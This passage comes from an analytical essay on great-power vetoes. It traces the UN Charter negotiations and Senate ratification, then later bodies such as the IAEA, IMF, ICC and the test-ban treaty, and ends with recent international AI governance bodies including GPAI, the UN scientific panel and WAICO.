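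Roberts considers three explanations for Stalin's change of mind. Stalin may have conceded the point in exchange for extra seats in the General Assembly, he may not have understood the formula, or he may have cared more about keeping his allies than about the risk of hostile debates. Roberts thinks the last is most likely. The possibility that Stalin misunderstood the formula deserves more weight than Roberts gives it, because Soviet delegates claimed four months later that the formula let them veto a discussion.

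At Dumbarton Oaks, Gromyko had asked for all sixteen Soviet republics to be members, and the Soviet Union eventually got two extra seats, for Ukraine and Byelorussia. Roosevelt worried about the American reaction and privately asked for the option of two more American votes, but he never used it. In 1920 the Senate had demanded as many votes in the League as the British Empire, but in 1945 it accepted a Charter that gave the United States one vote and the Soviet Union three.

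The formula became Article 27 of the Charter. The majority required in 1945 was seven of the Council's 11 members, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*. James's figure of six appears to be a mistake. The table combines the seven-vote majority with the list of decisions Pasvolsky gave Gromyko.

| Decision | League Council | Security Council, 1945 |
|---|---|---|
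| Procedure | Majority of members present | Any seven members |
| Recommending terms in a dispute | All members except the parties, for full legal effect | Seven, including every permanent member that is not a party |
| Trade sanctions | No vote required | Seven, including all five permanent members |
| Expelling a member | All members except the accused | Seven, including all five permanent members, before the Assembly votes |

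Fewer states had a veto under the UN Charter than in the League, but the veto protected them in more situations. Italy had a permanent seat on the League Council in 1935 but could not stop sanctions against itself. A permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto both sanctions against itself and its own expulsion.

Even without the veto, the seven-vote rule gave the United States some protection, since any five members voting together could defeat a proposal. In 1945 the United States could usually have found four allies on the Council, but the Soviet Union could not count on finding that many.

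### The smaller states at San Francisco

The conference that completed the Charter opened in San Francisco on 25 April 1945, two weeks after Roosevelt died and Harry Truman became president. The Soviet delegation soon saw how easily other countries could outvote it, when the conference admitted Argentina as a member over Soviet objections and with American and British support. Argentina had led the effort to expel the Soviet Union from the League.

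The smaller states proposed hundreds of amendments to the draft Charter. Herbert Evatt, who led the attack on the veto for Australia, suggested requiring three permanent members to defeat a proposal, or letting a regional body take over a matter when one of them vetoed it. He conceded that the states that would do the fighting could reasonably have a veto over it, but he objected to "a veto on a talking match."

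On 22 May the smaller states sent the sponsoring powers 23 questions about the veto. Question 19 was who would decide whether a matter was procedural, and so free from the veto. While preparing their answers, the great powers discovered that they disagreed. The State Department had said publicly in March that no state could veto a discussion, but on 1 June the Soviet side claimed that even discussing a dispute required unanimity. Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins, who was in Moscow to talk about Poland, raised the matter with Stalin on 6 June. Stalin called it insignificant and accepted the American position.

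Stettinius, by then secretary of state, wrote that there would have been no United Nations if Stalin had supported the Soviet claim. If he was right, the Americans would have refused a veto that was too broad as well as one that was too narrow. In January, Pasvolsky had similarly warned Gromyko that large groups of Americans were uneasy about requiring unanimity on everything.

The great powers answered the smaller states the next day. They would keep the voting rule as it stood, and the veto would apply to deciding whether a matter was procedural. A permanent member could therefore veto a decision to call something procedural and then veto the proposal itself. James writes that he might have advised the smaller states not to ask a question when they did not know the answer.

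The great powers also told the other delegations that without a veto there would be no United Nations. Tom Connally, an American delegate who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, tore up a copy of the draft in front of them. He told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report, "We tore up the charter!" In reply to another proposal, he said the United States could simply make an alliance with Britain and Russia.

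Connally had reason to know what the Senate would accept, so his warning is better evidence than most such threats. But he would also have had good reason to give it if he had thought a weaker veto could pass. The smaller states could not test his claim without risking the whole Charter.

On 20 June the committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with Colombia and Cuba against. Fifteen delegations, almost a third of the total, abstained. The British historian Charles Webster, who took part in the conference, thought the many challenges might have led the great powers to assert the veto more strongly.

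The five permanent members also insisted that no amendment could bind any of them without its consent, which let any one of the five keep the veto in the Charter for as long as it liked. They did so "against widespread opposition", according to a New Zealand parliamentary paper of 1947 in the National Library of New Zealand's collection. The provisional protocol of August 1943 had not included this protection.

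### Ratification by all five powers

Article 110 required all five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories to ratify the Charter before it took effect. The Treaty of Versailles had needed ratification only by Germany and three of the principal Allied powers, so the League could begin work in January 1920 even though the US Senate had rejected the treaty two months earlier. In 1945, the United Nations would not have come into existence if just over a third of the senators voting had opposed the Charter.

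Article 110 required all five powers to ratify the Charter before it took effect, so the UN, unlike the League, could not begin without the United States. The veto alone could not have ensured this. The founders could also have required all five to ratify a Charter that had no veto and let the Council decide everything by majority.

The clause also meant that a Senate vote against the Charter would deny the organisation to every country, whereas senators who rejected the Covenant could tell themselves that other countries would still have their League. This probably made a vote against the Charter harder to defend. The clause strengthened Connally's position at San Francisco too, because the other delegations could not go ahead without the United States.

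### The Senate vote and what had changed since 1919

The Senate approved the Charter on 28 July 1945 by 89 votes to 2, 28 more than it needed, with five senators not voting. Lodge's grandson, Henry Cabot Lodge Jr., said his grandfather would have approved of the treaty, and James attributes the remark to the veto "and other features". The elder Lodge had been offered a veto in 1919 and still asked for fourteen reservations, so the other features must have mattered a good deal.

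| | Covenant, 1919 to 1920 | Charter, 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| American power to block Council action | Yes, in most cases | Yes, in most cases |
| Standing obligation to protect other members' territory | Yes, in Article 10 | No |
| Duty to impose trade sanctions | Automatic | Only after a Council decision |
| Part of a peace treaty | Yes | No |
| Could begin without the United States | Yes | No |
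| Republicans in the American delegation | One, with no senators | Three of seven, including a leading senator |
| Last Senate vote | 49 to 35, seven short | 89 to 2 |

The leading senator was Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan. James reports that Vandenberg was "thrilled" by how conservative the veto was from a nationalist point of view. The other Republican delegates were Charles Eaton, a member of the House, and Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota.

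The Charter had no equivalent of Article 10, and members would supply troops only under special agreements with the Security Council. During the debate, senators asked how the United States would approve these agreements. Truman wrote from the Potsdam conference on 27 July, the day before the vote, that many senators had said either a treaty or a majority vote in both houses would do (Congressional Record, 1945). Borah had complained in 1919 that one delegate would be able to commit the country to war. Under either of the 1945 procedures, senators would vote on supplying troops before any delegate could commit those troops.

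The State Department also ran its first large publicity campaign. Van der Merwe and Hadshar report that it sent the Dumbarton Oaks proposals to more than 1.25 million people and distributed a film about them. Private groups did even more, and one of them, the Woodrow Wilson Foundation, nearly went bankrupt mailing out free copies. The share of Americans who had heard of Dumbarton Oaks rose from 43% in December 1944 to 60% in March 1945. Support for holding the San Francisco conference rose from 60% in January to 80% after Yalta. The polls cannot separate the campaign's effect from the effects of approaching victory and the announcement at Yalta, which may have mattered more.

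James also mentions economic hopes, with southerners looking forward to a revival of the cotton trade and to strong military bases, and northerners to a recovery of trade and finance. The largest change since Wilson's time was probably the war. Wilson asked the Senate to approve League membership after the fighting in Europe had ended, but in July 1945 American troops were still fighting Japan, and many senators had seen what followed the Senate's refusal to join the League.

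With so many changes at once, the vote cannot measure the effect of any one of them. But it is evidence against the common claim, made by Van der Merwe and Hadshar, that Congress rejected the League because it lacked a veto. Article 5 of the Covenant would have given the United States one. The American veto was among the things that changed least between the two votes, so it cannot by itself explain why the results were so different.

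The veto may still have been one of several things senators required. It also gave more protection in 1945, because it no longer left duties like those in Articles 10 and 16 of the League Covenant in force, so senators who had not trusted a veto in 1919 had more reason to trust this one.

Without the veto, the Charter would have failed in the Senate only if at least 29 of the 89 senators who supported it had voted against it. Truman wrote in his memoirs that without a veto "no arrangement would have passed the Senate", and that all his civil and military experts had favoured the veto. He was probably right about a Charter that let other countries send American troops to war by majority vote.

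It is less clear whether the Senate would have accepted a milder alternative, such as the option in Hull's plan that let an outvoted great power decline to take part in enforcement. That option, which nobody put to the Senate, would have met the concern about American troops without letting one state block everyone else. But it would not have protected the United States from action by the others, and Vandenberg and Connally might well have rejected it.

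### Whether the veto was necessary

Van der Merwe and Hadshar broadly support Goldstone's claim that the great powers would not have joined without a veto, and they call the veto "likely close to inevitable". They wrote their note for Forethought, a research organisation interested in how countries might agree to govern advanced AI. They describe it as tentative, based on 20 hours of work and not reviewed by specialists. Besides the demands of Congress, they cite the great powers' ability to block amendments to the draft, and they note that a veto for the United States would have required one for the Soviet Union. They add that the founders expected the United Nations to have serious armed forces, which made control over their use more important.

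James calls the vetoes "evitable", but he also says that there could have been no United Nations with fewer than three vetoes. Van der Merwe and Hadshar likewise think that France's seat was highly contingent, and that the broad use of the veto may have been too.

France is the best example of how open the details were. Before San Francisco its government had signalled that it would not take a permanent seat, so it was evidently prepared to join without a veto. It changed its mind partly because Stettinius pressed it to accept. Once its leaders saw that other states would have a veto, they wanted one to protect their colonies from interference. Roosevelt also considered a sixth permanent seat, for Brazil. The veto's scope was unsettled too, and the great powers were still arguing about whether it applied to discussion less than three weeks before they signed the Charter.

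The Charter may still have needed some form of veto. The American journalist James Reston wrote in 1946 that attempts to weaken it failed because the Soviet government and the American Senate both opposed them, and no group of nations could withstand "such a coalition". In a later UN debate on Cuban and Australian proposals to change the rule, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky said that Roosevelt had devised the formula to break the deadlock, according to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand. He was right about the formula, but the Soviet government had done most to create the deadlock.

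Goldstone's claim is strongest for the Soviet Union, which had been expelled from the League, expected to be in a minority in the UN, and refused throughout to give up its veto over enforcement. It is plausible for the United States, provided that the Senate's approval also depended on removing the duties it had rejected in 1919. There is much less evidence for Britain and China. Both wanted a veto, but James gives no instance of either making it a condition of membership before June 1945, when all the permanent members took the same position. By then the Americans and the Soviets had settled the matter, and Britain and China had no reason to ask for less.

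## What later international bodies show, 1946 to 2026

Less than a year after signing the Charter, the United States offered to give up its Security Council veto in matters of atomic energy. The offer failed, but governments have since founded many international bodies on terms different from the Council's. These bodies provide some evidence on step 3 of the argument, that a veto brings great powers in, and on step 4, that a body with the great powers achieves more than one without them.

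Great powers often join bodies in which they have no veto. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) cites a count of intergovernmental organisations after the Second World War, in which about 45% decided by majority, 35% by unanimity and 20% by weighted votes. The overview is a rough note that relies partly on conversations with language models, so its figures are only a guide. It also reports that security bodies are more likely than others to require unanimity. If step 3 is true at all, it is probably true of bodies that could seriously harm a great power.

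### The Baruch Plan

The financier Bernard Baruch represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a twelve-member body that the General Assembly had created in January 1946. He presented the American plan that June, in a speech reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every activity that could produce a bomb, take control of the world's uranium and thorium, and license and inspect all other atomic work. Once the system was operating, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

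The treaty would fix penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. Under the Charter, any permanent member could have blocked such a penalty, so Baruch wanted to remove the veto for atomic offences. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. He argued that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate.

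Baruch's offer is some evidence against the claim that the United States would never join a powerful body without a veto. But the Americans would have given up little. They had the only bombs, would keep them until the controls worked, and could expect most other members to vote with them. Baruch also made the offer subject to American "constitutional processes", and the Senate never voted on the plan.

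The UN Atomic Energy Commission, where no government had a veto, adopted the Baruch Plan on 30 December 1946. Summaries often confuse the votes that other governments took on the plan. Van der Merwe and Hadshar, for example, write that it failed that day because of a Soviet veto.

| Date | Body | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 1946 | Atomic Energy Commission | Approve the American plan in principle | 10 to 0, Poland abstaining, Soviet delegate taking no part |
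| 30 December 1946 | Atomic Energy Commission | Adopt a report that included the ban on vetoes | 10 to 0, Soviet Union and Poland abstaining |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Approve the majority's plan | 9 to 2, blocked by the Soviet veto |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Send the reports to the General Assembly | 9 to 0, Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining |
| 4 November 1948 | General Assembly | Approve the majority's plan | 40 to 6 |

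The first result comes from The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved* (1946), and the second from Kihss's New York Herald Tribune report, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). The Security Council received the Commission's report and asked for a second in March 1947, so the Soviet Union did not need to use its veto for another fifteen months.

The American government expected the Soviet veto of June 1948 and had planned for it. In a telegram that the US State Department later published, the secretary of state told his delegation to use the debate to show the world that the majority's plan was sound and that the Soviet Union had refused it. If the Soviet delegate unexpectedly voted yes, the Council was to adjourn while the delegation waited for new instructions. The plan had already failed when the veto formally ended it in the Council.

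Keeping the veto would probably not have won Soviet agreement. Gromyko, by then the Soviet delegate, objected that the plan amounted to revising the Charter, but a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) lists two other objections. He wanted the control system placed under the Security Council and atomic weapons banned by governments before they did anything else. He accepted one part of the American position. Kihss quotes him as saying that the inspection bodies should decide by majority "in appropriate cases".

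Soviet documents suggest that Stalin's wish for his own bomb was a deeper obstacle than the veto. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and his diplomats were partly trying to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. A Soviet veto over punishment would not have made Stalin any more willing to hand his uranium mines and plants to an international authority.

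The ban on vetoes would also have achieved less than Baruch claimed. Punishing the Soviet Union for building a bomb would probably have meant war, whatever the treaty's voting rule. The Commission noted in its report that a grave violation might give other states a right of self-defence, which no veto could have taken away.

A former scientific adviser to the French delegation argued in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that a more modest agreement had been available. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty much like the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, and he thought that if every state had accepted such a treaty in 1948, it could have slowed the arms race or even prevented it. That view is optimistic given Stalin's bomb programme, but he was probably right that states could have agreed more easily on lighter duties. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved its Atomic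 Energy Commission in 1952.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a less demanding body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in December 1953. It would spread the peaceful use of nuclear technology and check that countries did not use its help to make weapons. The agency began work in 1957 with the United States and the Soviet Union as members, and neither had a veto.

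They did have a secure place on the Agency's Board of Governors. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the negotiations through the Agency's archives. The United States sent a draft to the Soviet Union in July 1955, and twelve states, including both superpowers, worked on it the following year. The draft gave ten of the Board's sixteen seats to contributors of technical help and nuclear material and left six for election. Israel complained that no major international body chose its governing organ by "so tortuous a method". India's delegate warned that control by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before. The twelve states settled on a Board of 23, which later amendments enlarged to 35.

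Under the IAEA's current Statute, the outgoing Board designates to the next Board the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and the most advanced member in each of eight regions that the ten do not cover. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, elects the other 22. Each Board member has one vote. Most decisions need only a simple majority, but the budget needs two thirds.

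A designated state can therefore keep its seat as long as its nuclear industry stays advanced, but it can lose any vote. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, even though Russia and China voted against. Either could have blocked the finding if it had held a veto like the one in the Security Council.

The technical test also keeps the Board from removing a state for its conduct elsewhere. When the Board designated members for 2026–27, the European Union (2026) called it "unacceptable" that Russia, a designated member, was violating another member's territory, but acknowledged that the Board had followed the Statute. The League's Council was able to expel the Soviet Union in 1939 without counting the Soviet vote. The IAEA's Conference can suspend a member's privileges by a two-thirds vote, but only for persistent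 breaches of the Statute or of agreements made under it.

The IAEA could also have begun without either superpower. Its statute required eighteen ratifications to take effect, including any three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. Article 110 of the UN Charter, by contrast, had required ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council. No single government could prevent the Agency from starting, and both superpowers joined anyway.

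Amendments work in a similar way. They bind every member once two thirds of the Conference has approved them and two thirds of all members have accepted them, though a member unwilling to accept an amendment may leave. When the US Senate consented to the Statute in 1957, it attached an understanding that the country would leave if an amendment passed that the Senate had formally rejected. Like the senators of 1919, it wanted control over what the United States was bound to do, and it got this without a stronger vote for the American delegate.

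### Why the superpowers accepted majority rule

The International Atomic Energy Agency had little power over states that already produced their own nuclear fuel. Its safeguards, the inspections and accounting rules for nuclear material, applied only when it assisted a project or a government asked for them. These states were unlikely to need its assistance, so they could belong to the Agency without admitting inspectors to their weapons plants.

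The IAEA's penalties are limited as well. If its Board finds a violation, it must call on the state to correct it and report the case to the Security Council, the General Assembly and all IAEA members. The Board can also cut off the Agency's assistance and ask for the return of equipment and materials. Stronger penalties, such as trade sanctions, are left to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can still veto them.

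This division of labour has been useful because a majority of the IAEA's Board can establish facts and declare a violation even when a great power objects. But the Board cannot make a state comply. In June 2026 the Agency's director general told the Board that the conflict over Iran had harmed the safeguards system (IAEA, 2026).

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the Agency much more to inspect. Members without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, but the treaty exempted the five countries that already had such weapons, which are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. Even with this exemption, France and China did not join until 1992.

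China joined the IAEA in 1984. That year members also adopted an amendment that made room for China by raising the number of seats for the most advanced states from nine to ten. The amendment took more than five years to come into force. The prospect of a seat may well have mattered to the Chinese government, but it joined without a veto and before the extra seat legally existed. The Agency could add a state to the privileged group without taking a seat from another state or adding a veto.

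The Board has been hard to reform even though no member has a veto. In 1999 the Conference approved a further enlargement, which two thirds of the membership must accept. Mayhew finds that only 68 states had done so by 2025. The number needed had risen from 96 in 2007 to 120 because new states joined. The amendment also requires a list that assigns every member to a region, which 90% of those voting must approve. Some diplomats told Mayhew that even a draft list would be politically untouchable. Kazakhstan tried for more than thirty years to enter a regional group so that it could stand for election.

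### Weighted votes and reserved seats

Some bodies give the strongest states extra votes instead of an explicit veto. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), founded in December 1945, votes depend mainly on the size of a member's economy. The most important decisions require 85% of the votes, and the United States holds more than 15%, so it can block them alone. No other country can. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the IMF's founding agreement but did not join.

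The American veto in the IMF delayed a reform that other members wanted. In 2010 they agreed to give China and other growing economies more votes, but the change could not take effect until Congress approved it in December 2015. In the meantime China led the founding of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which also weights its votes. Britain and other American allies joined the bank, but the United States did not. The veto helped to keep the United States in the IMF, but resentment of the voting shares probably gave China a reason to build its own institution.

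Intelsat, a satellite communications organisation founded in 1964, is a better example of a great power trading control for participation. According to Forethought, the United States could have built the system alone but wanted the good publicity of an international organisation. Under the first agreement, important decisions needed the American votes plus votes from other members equal to 12.5% of the total. If 60 days passed without a decision, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the Americans could get without European support. This gave the United States a veto and nearly gave it control.

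The International Seabed Authority, which governs mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, shows that such privileges can fail to secure American membership. In 1994, governments rewrote the Authority's rules, largely to meet American objections. They reserved a Council seat for the world's largest economy in a group of four large mineral consumers, any three of which can block most important decisions. The American government signed the new terms that year, but the Senate has never voted on them. Forethought tentatively attributes American absence to the lack of weighted voting, but that explanation seems too simple given these concessions.

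The International Seabed Authority has issued exploration contracts without the United States. But in April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law, and a company applied within days. As with American oil in 1935, an outside power could undermine the members' rules by offering companies a way around them.

### The test-ban treaty

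The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went further than the Charter to avoid starting without important states. It can take effect only after ratification by 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the final negotiations. Each of them, including North Korea, can therefore stop the treaty from taking effect for anyone.

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999 by 48 votes to 51, far short of the two thirds required. Opponents mainly doubted that other countries' tests could be detected and that American warheads would remain reliable without testing. No member of the treaty's 51-seat Executive Council would have had a veto, and an inspection on a member's territory would have needed 30 votes. Some opponents feared that the council would do too little against other countries because 30 votes would be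 hard to get, and a veto would have made inspections even harder to approve.

Eight of the 44 countries have never ratified. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have only signed, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. A ninth country, Russia, ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify.

The treaty's monitoring network works even though the treaty is not in force. A preparatory commission in Vienna runs about 300 of a planned 337 stations and laboratories, which monitor for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the atmosphere. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. But inspectors cannot visit a suspected site until the treaty is in force, so members have no means of settling a disputed case on the ground.

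This is moderately good evidence against the strongest form of step 4, because a body can do technical work before every great power has accepted its treaty. But the United States signed the treaty, has paid a large share of the network's costs and has supplied data from stations on its territory, so the network does not show what a body could do if the United States stayed away entirely.

### The International Criminal Court

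The International Criminal Court comes closer to that situation. It tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Its treaty needed ratification by any 60 states and took effect in 2002. The United States and Russia signed it and later said they would not become members, and China never signed.

At the founding conference of the International Criminal Court in 1998, the American government asked for something very like a veto. It wanted prosecutions to require the Security Council's approval, which any permanent member could have blocked. Other governments refused, but they let the Council suspend a case for a year at a time. Suspension requires a resolution, so a permanent member can use its veto to keep a case going.

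The refusal fits step 3, since three great powers stayed out of a court that could try their citizens and gave them no veto. Yet Britain and France joined on the same terms. The American veto that the conference rejected might not have brought the United States in either, because many senators opposed any international court with jurisdiction over American soldiers.

The absence of the United States, Russia and China has weakened the International Criminal Court considerably. The Court normally has jurisdiction only over crimes committed by members' nationals or on members' territory, unless the Security Council refers a case to it. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a referral of the war in Syria. The Court issued a warrant for the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in March 2023, but when he visited Mongolia, a member, in 2024, its government did not arrest him. The warrant did have some effect,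 because he stayed away from a 2023 summit in South Africa, which is also a member.

The United States has also used its economic power against the Court. By the end of 2025 the Trump administration had imposed sanctions on eleven judges and prosecutors, mostly over investigations of Israeli and American conduct. The sanctions freeze their assets and bar American companies and banks from serving them. Hungary gave notice that year that it would leave the Court, after receiving the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for whom the Court had also issued a warrant.

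The Court can still prosecute people whom no great power protects. In March 2025 the Philippines handed over its former president Rodrigo Duterte, and in October the judges convicted a militia leader for crimes in Darfur, a case that the Security Council had referred. The Court would have had more money and more help with arrests if the United States, Russia and China had joined, but it would never have issued the warrant for Putin if each of them had held a veto. Whether their membership would be worth the vetoes depends on whether it matters more for the Court to reach more countries or to be able to accuse the strongest.

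### Whether a veto keeps a state in

A veto might be more useful for keeping great powers in an organisation than for attracting them. Recent American decisions seem to support this. In January 2025 Trump ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization, where the United States had one vote, like every other member. The withdrawal took effect a year later. In July 2025 his administration announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, at the end of 2026. In January 2026 he directed the government to leave 66 more bodies, 31 of them connected with the UN. The United States kept its permanent seat on the Security Council and its veto.

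The comparison is weak. Because a permanent seat on the Security Council comes with UN membership, a state cannot leave the Council and remain in the rest of the UN on the same terms. Giving up the seat would therefore be a far larger step than leaving a health agency. The administration also left many of the bodies because it objected to their work on subjects such as climate and gender, and it stayed in the IAEA, where the United States has no veto.

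Some of the bodies the United States chose to leave gave it a veto. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, one of the 66 bodies, adopts its reports by consensus, so American delegates could have blocked text they disliked. The United States also left UNESCO in 1984, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. It had an equal vote and no veto throughout, so the voting rule cannot explain these changes.

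The Soviet boycott of the Security Council in 1950 is better evidence for the claim. The Soviet Union stopped attending in January to protest against China's representation on the Council. In June and July the Council recommended military help for South Korea, which a Soviet delegate would have vetoed. The Soviet Union returned in August and did not repeat the boycott. A state with a veto has a strong reason to attend a body that can act in its absence. Japan, Germany and Italy left the League even though they could veto most of its decisions, but they had less reason to fear what it would do without them.

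### Voting privileges and participation compared

In these cases, whether a great power joined a body depended more on what the body could do to it than on how the body voted. The superpowers accepted majority rule in the IAEA because its inspectors had no right to enter their weapons plants. Stalin would have rejected the international atomic authority that Baruch proposed even with a veto. A veto is one way to limit what a body can do to a state, and it was probably indispensable in bodies that could order sanctions or the use of force, such as the Security Council.

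The evidence for step 4 is mixed. Bodies without the great powers have monitored, investigated and sometimes punished, but mostly where no great power actively resisted. Bodies that include them and give them a veto have not reliably done more. The cases in the table are few and not a random sample, so they can refute a strict rule more easily than they can establish a new one.

| Body | Voting privilege for great powers | United States, Russia and China | What it could do |
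|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, 1945 | Veto for five states | All three | Order sanctions and force when none of the five objects |
| International Monetary Fund, 1945 | Weighted votes, with an American veto on the largest decisions | All three now, though the Soviet Union stayed out | Lend on conditions |
| Atomic authority, proposed 1946 | None over punishment | Soviet Union refused | Never founded |
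| World Health Organization, 1948 | None | Russia and China; United States left in 2026 | Coordinate and advise on health |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | Designated seats, no veto | All three | Inspect where states have agreed, and declare violations |
| International Seabed Authority, 1994 | Reserved seat for the United States, and groups able to block | Russia and China | License exploration by its members' companies |
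| Test-ban treaty, 1996 | None in its council, but 44 states can each prevent it from starting | All three signed, none is bound by ratification | Detect explosions, without inspections |
| International Criminal Court, 2002 | None | None of the three | Try individuals whom members arrest |

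## AI agencies proposed and founded, 2019 to 2026

Since 2020 the United States and China have each helped to found international AI bodies, usually without the other. These bodies coordinate, advise and train, but none can inspect a developer or order sanctions, so a great power risks little by joining. They still bear on step 3 of the argument, because each government had to decide what it wanted before joining or leading one, and it seldom asked for a stronger vote.

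### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, at the 2019 Group of Seven (G7) summit in Biarritz. Every G7 member except the United States supported it. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), Canada and France saw the panel as a check on the American preference for leaving AI to the market.

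The first Trump administration changed its mind and joined in 2020 as one of 15 founding members. According to Brookings, its motives included shaping the new body and building a coalition to isolate China. The panel became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) because the administration wanted no association with the climate panel. The United States also supported placing it at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and suggested basing it on the OECD's 2019 AI principles.

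The more important American demand, shared by some large European governments, was that only governments should set policy and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. France, by contrast, had spoken of a body that would propose guidelines for AI development. The demand limited what GPAI could do, much as the Senate's reservations had limited what the Covenant could require.

The experts who joined GPAI expected to recommend policy, and Brookings blames confusion about their role for a "dearth of useful outputs". Canada and France, the founders, ran the substantive work through centres in Montreal and Paris, and other members thought the two countries controlled GPAI. Contributions were small or voluntary, which made the budget unstable and led to frequent staff turnover.

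In July 2024 the OECD announced that GPAI would merge with the OECD's own work on AI. The combined group would have 44 member countries, not including China. According to Forethought, the OECD normally decides by unanimity, so its members can block decisions they dislike. But the United States had joined GPAI four years before the merger, and its known demands then were for a say over GPAI's name, host and purpose.

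The wish to isolate China does not fit the usual lesson of the League, which led Roosevelt's planners to want every great power inside the United Nations. The United States joined the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 partly because China was outside it. A voting rule that attracted both countries would have defeated that purpose.

### The UN's dialogue and scientific panel

The UN has tried to include every member state. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all 193 states. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

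Neither body can bind a government. The international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras writes that these initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) add in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the Assembly has authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

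The United States attended only at a working level. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. The American side argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Six months earlier, Trump had ordered his government out of 66 international bodies. His administration still took part in a forum where it had no special vote, presumably because the forum had no power over it.

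The consultations before the Geneva meeting produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, which means helping countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. Governments are therefore likely to be more interested in a body that offers training and technology, as China's organisation mostly does, than in one that offers restrictions.

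### Weighted votes in a joint project

Forethought's overview of voting rules briefly considers a more ambitious body, a joint project in which several countries would develop AI. It tentatively concludes that the United States' Western allies could accept weighted votes in such a project. Most opposition to weighted voting has come from developing countries, and Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with only about 3% and 1% of the votes. Forethought concedes that countries may accept small shares only in lending institutions, or only where members contribute large sums. A joint AI project would probably require large contributions.

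ITER, an international project to develop fusion power, is a precedent that includes both the United States and China. Its members' votes are weighted by their contributions. The European Union has about 45% of the vote, and no other member has more than about 10%. However, the members must agree unanimously to elect the director-general, set the budget, admit a member or amend the rules. Each member can therefore veto the most important decisions, whatever its share of the vote.

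ITER shows that the United States and China can both accept a minority share in a technical project. It is weaker evidence about frontier AI, because neither government expects a fusion reactor to give the other a military advantage. A unanimity rule might also work badly for an AI project whose members had to respond quickly to a dangerous result. Forethought cites a survey in which staff of international organisations thought consensus rules made those organisations worse at solving problems.

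### WAICO's purposes and organs

China's government chose to give members equal votes in the organisation it founded, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Magliveras describes the agreement article by article.

Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes:

- developing human-centred AI that is available to everyone
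- expanding international cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment
- narrowing the gap between countries in access to AI
- dealing jointly with the risks of AI and promoting its safe and ethical use

Article 3 restricts WAICO to civilian AI. The functions it lists include matching supply with demand among members, building capacity, aligning national strategies and technical standards, encouraging open-source development, and promoting convergence with the UN's work. None of these involves inspecting laboratories or penalising states, and the restriction to civilian AI excludes the military matters over which a great power would be most likely to want a veto.

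Magliveras thinks WAICO could still become a source of binding rules, perhaps as principles and guidelines that would not need a separate treaty, and could then bring them to the UN dialogue. That may be too ambitious, because functions such as building "policy consensus" and sharing best practice suggest that WAICO would issue recommendations rather than binding rules. A member that disliked a rule would have good grounds for arguing that it had never agreed to be bound.

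WAICO has only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. Every member sits on the Council, which elects its chair with geographical balance in mind. The Council can also create subsidiary bodies. Unlike the League and the UN, WAICO has no smaller council in which a great power could hold a permanent seat.

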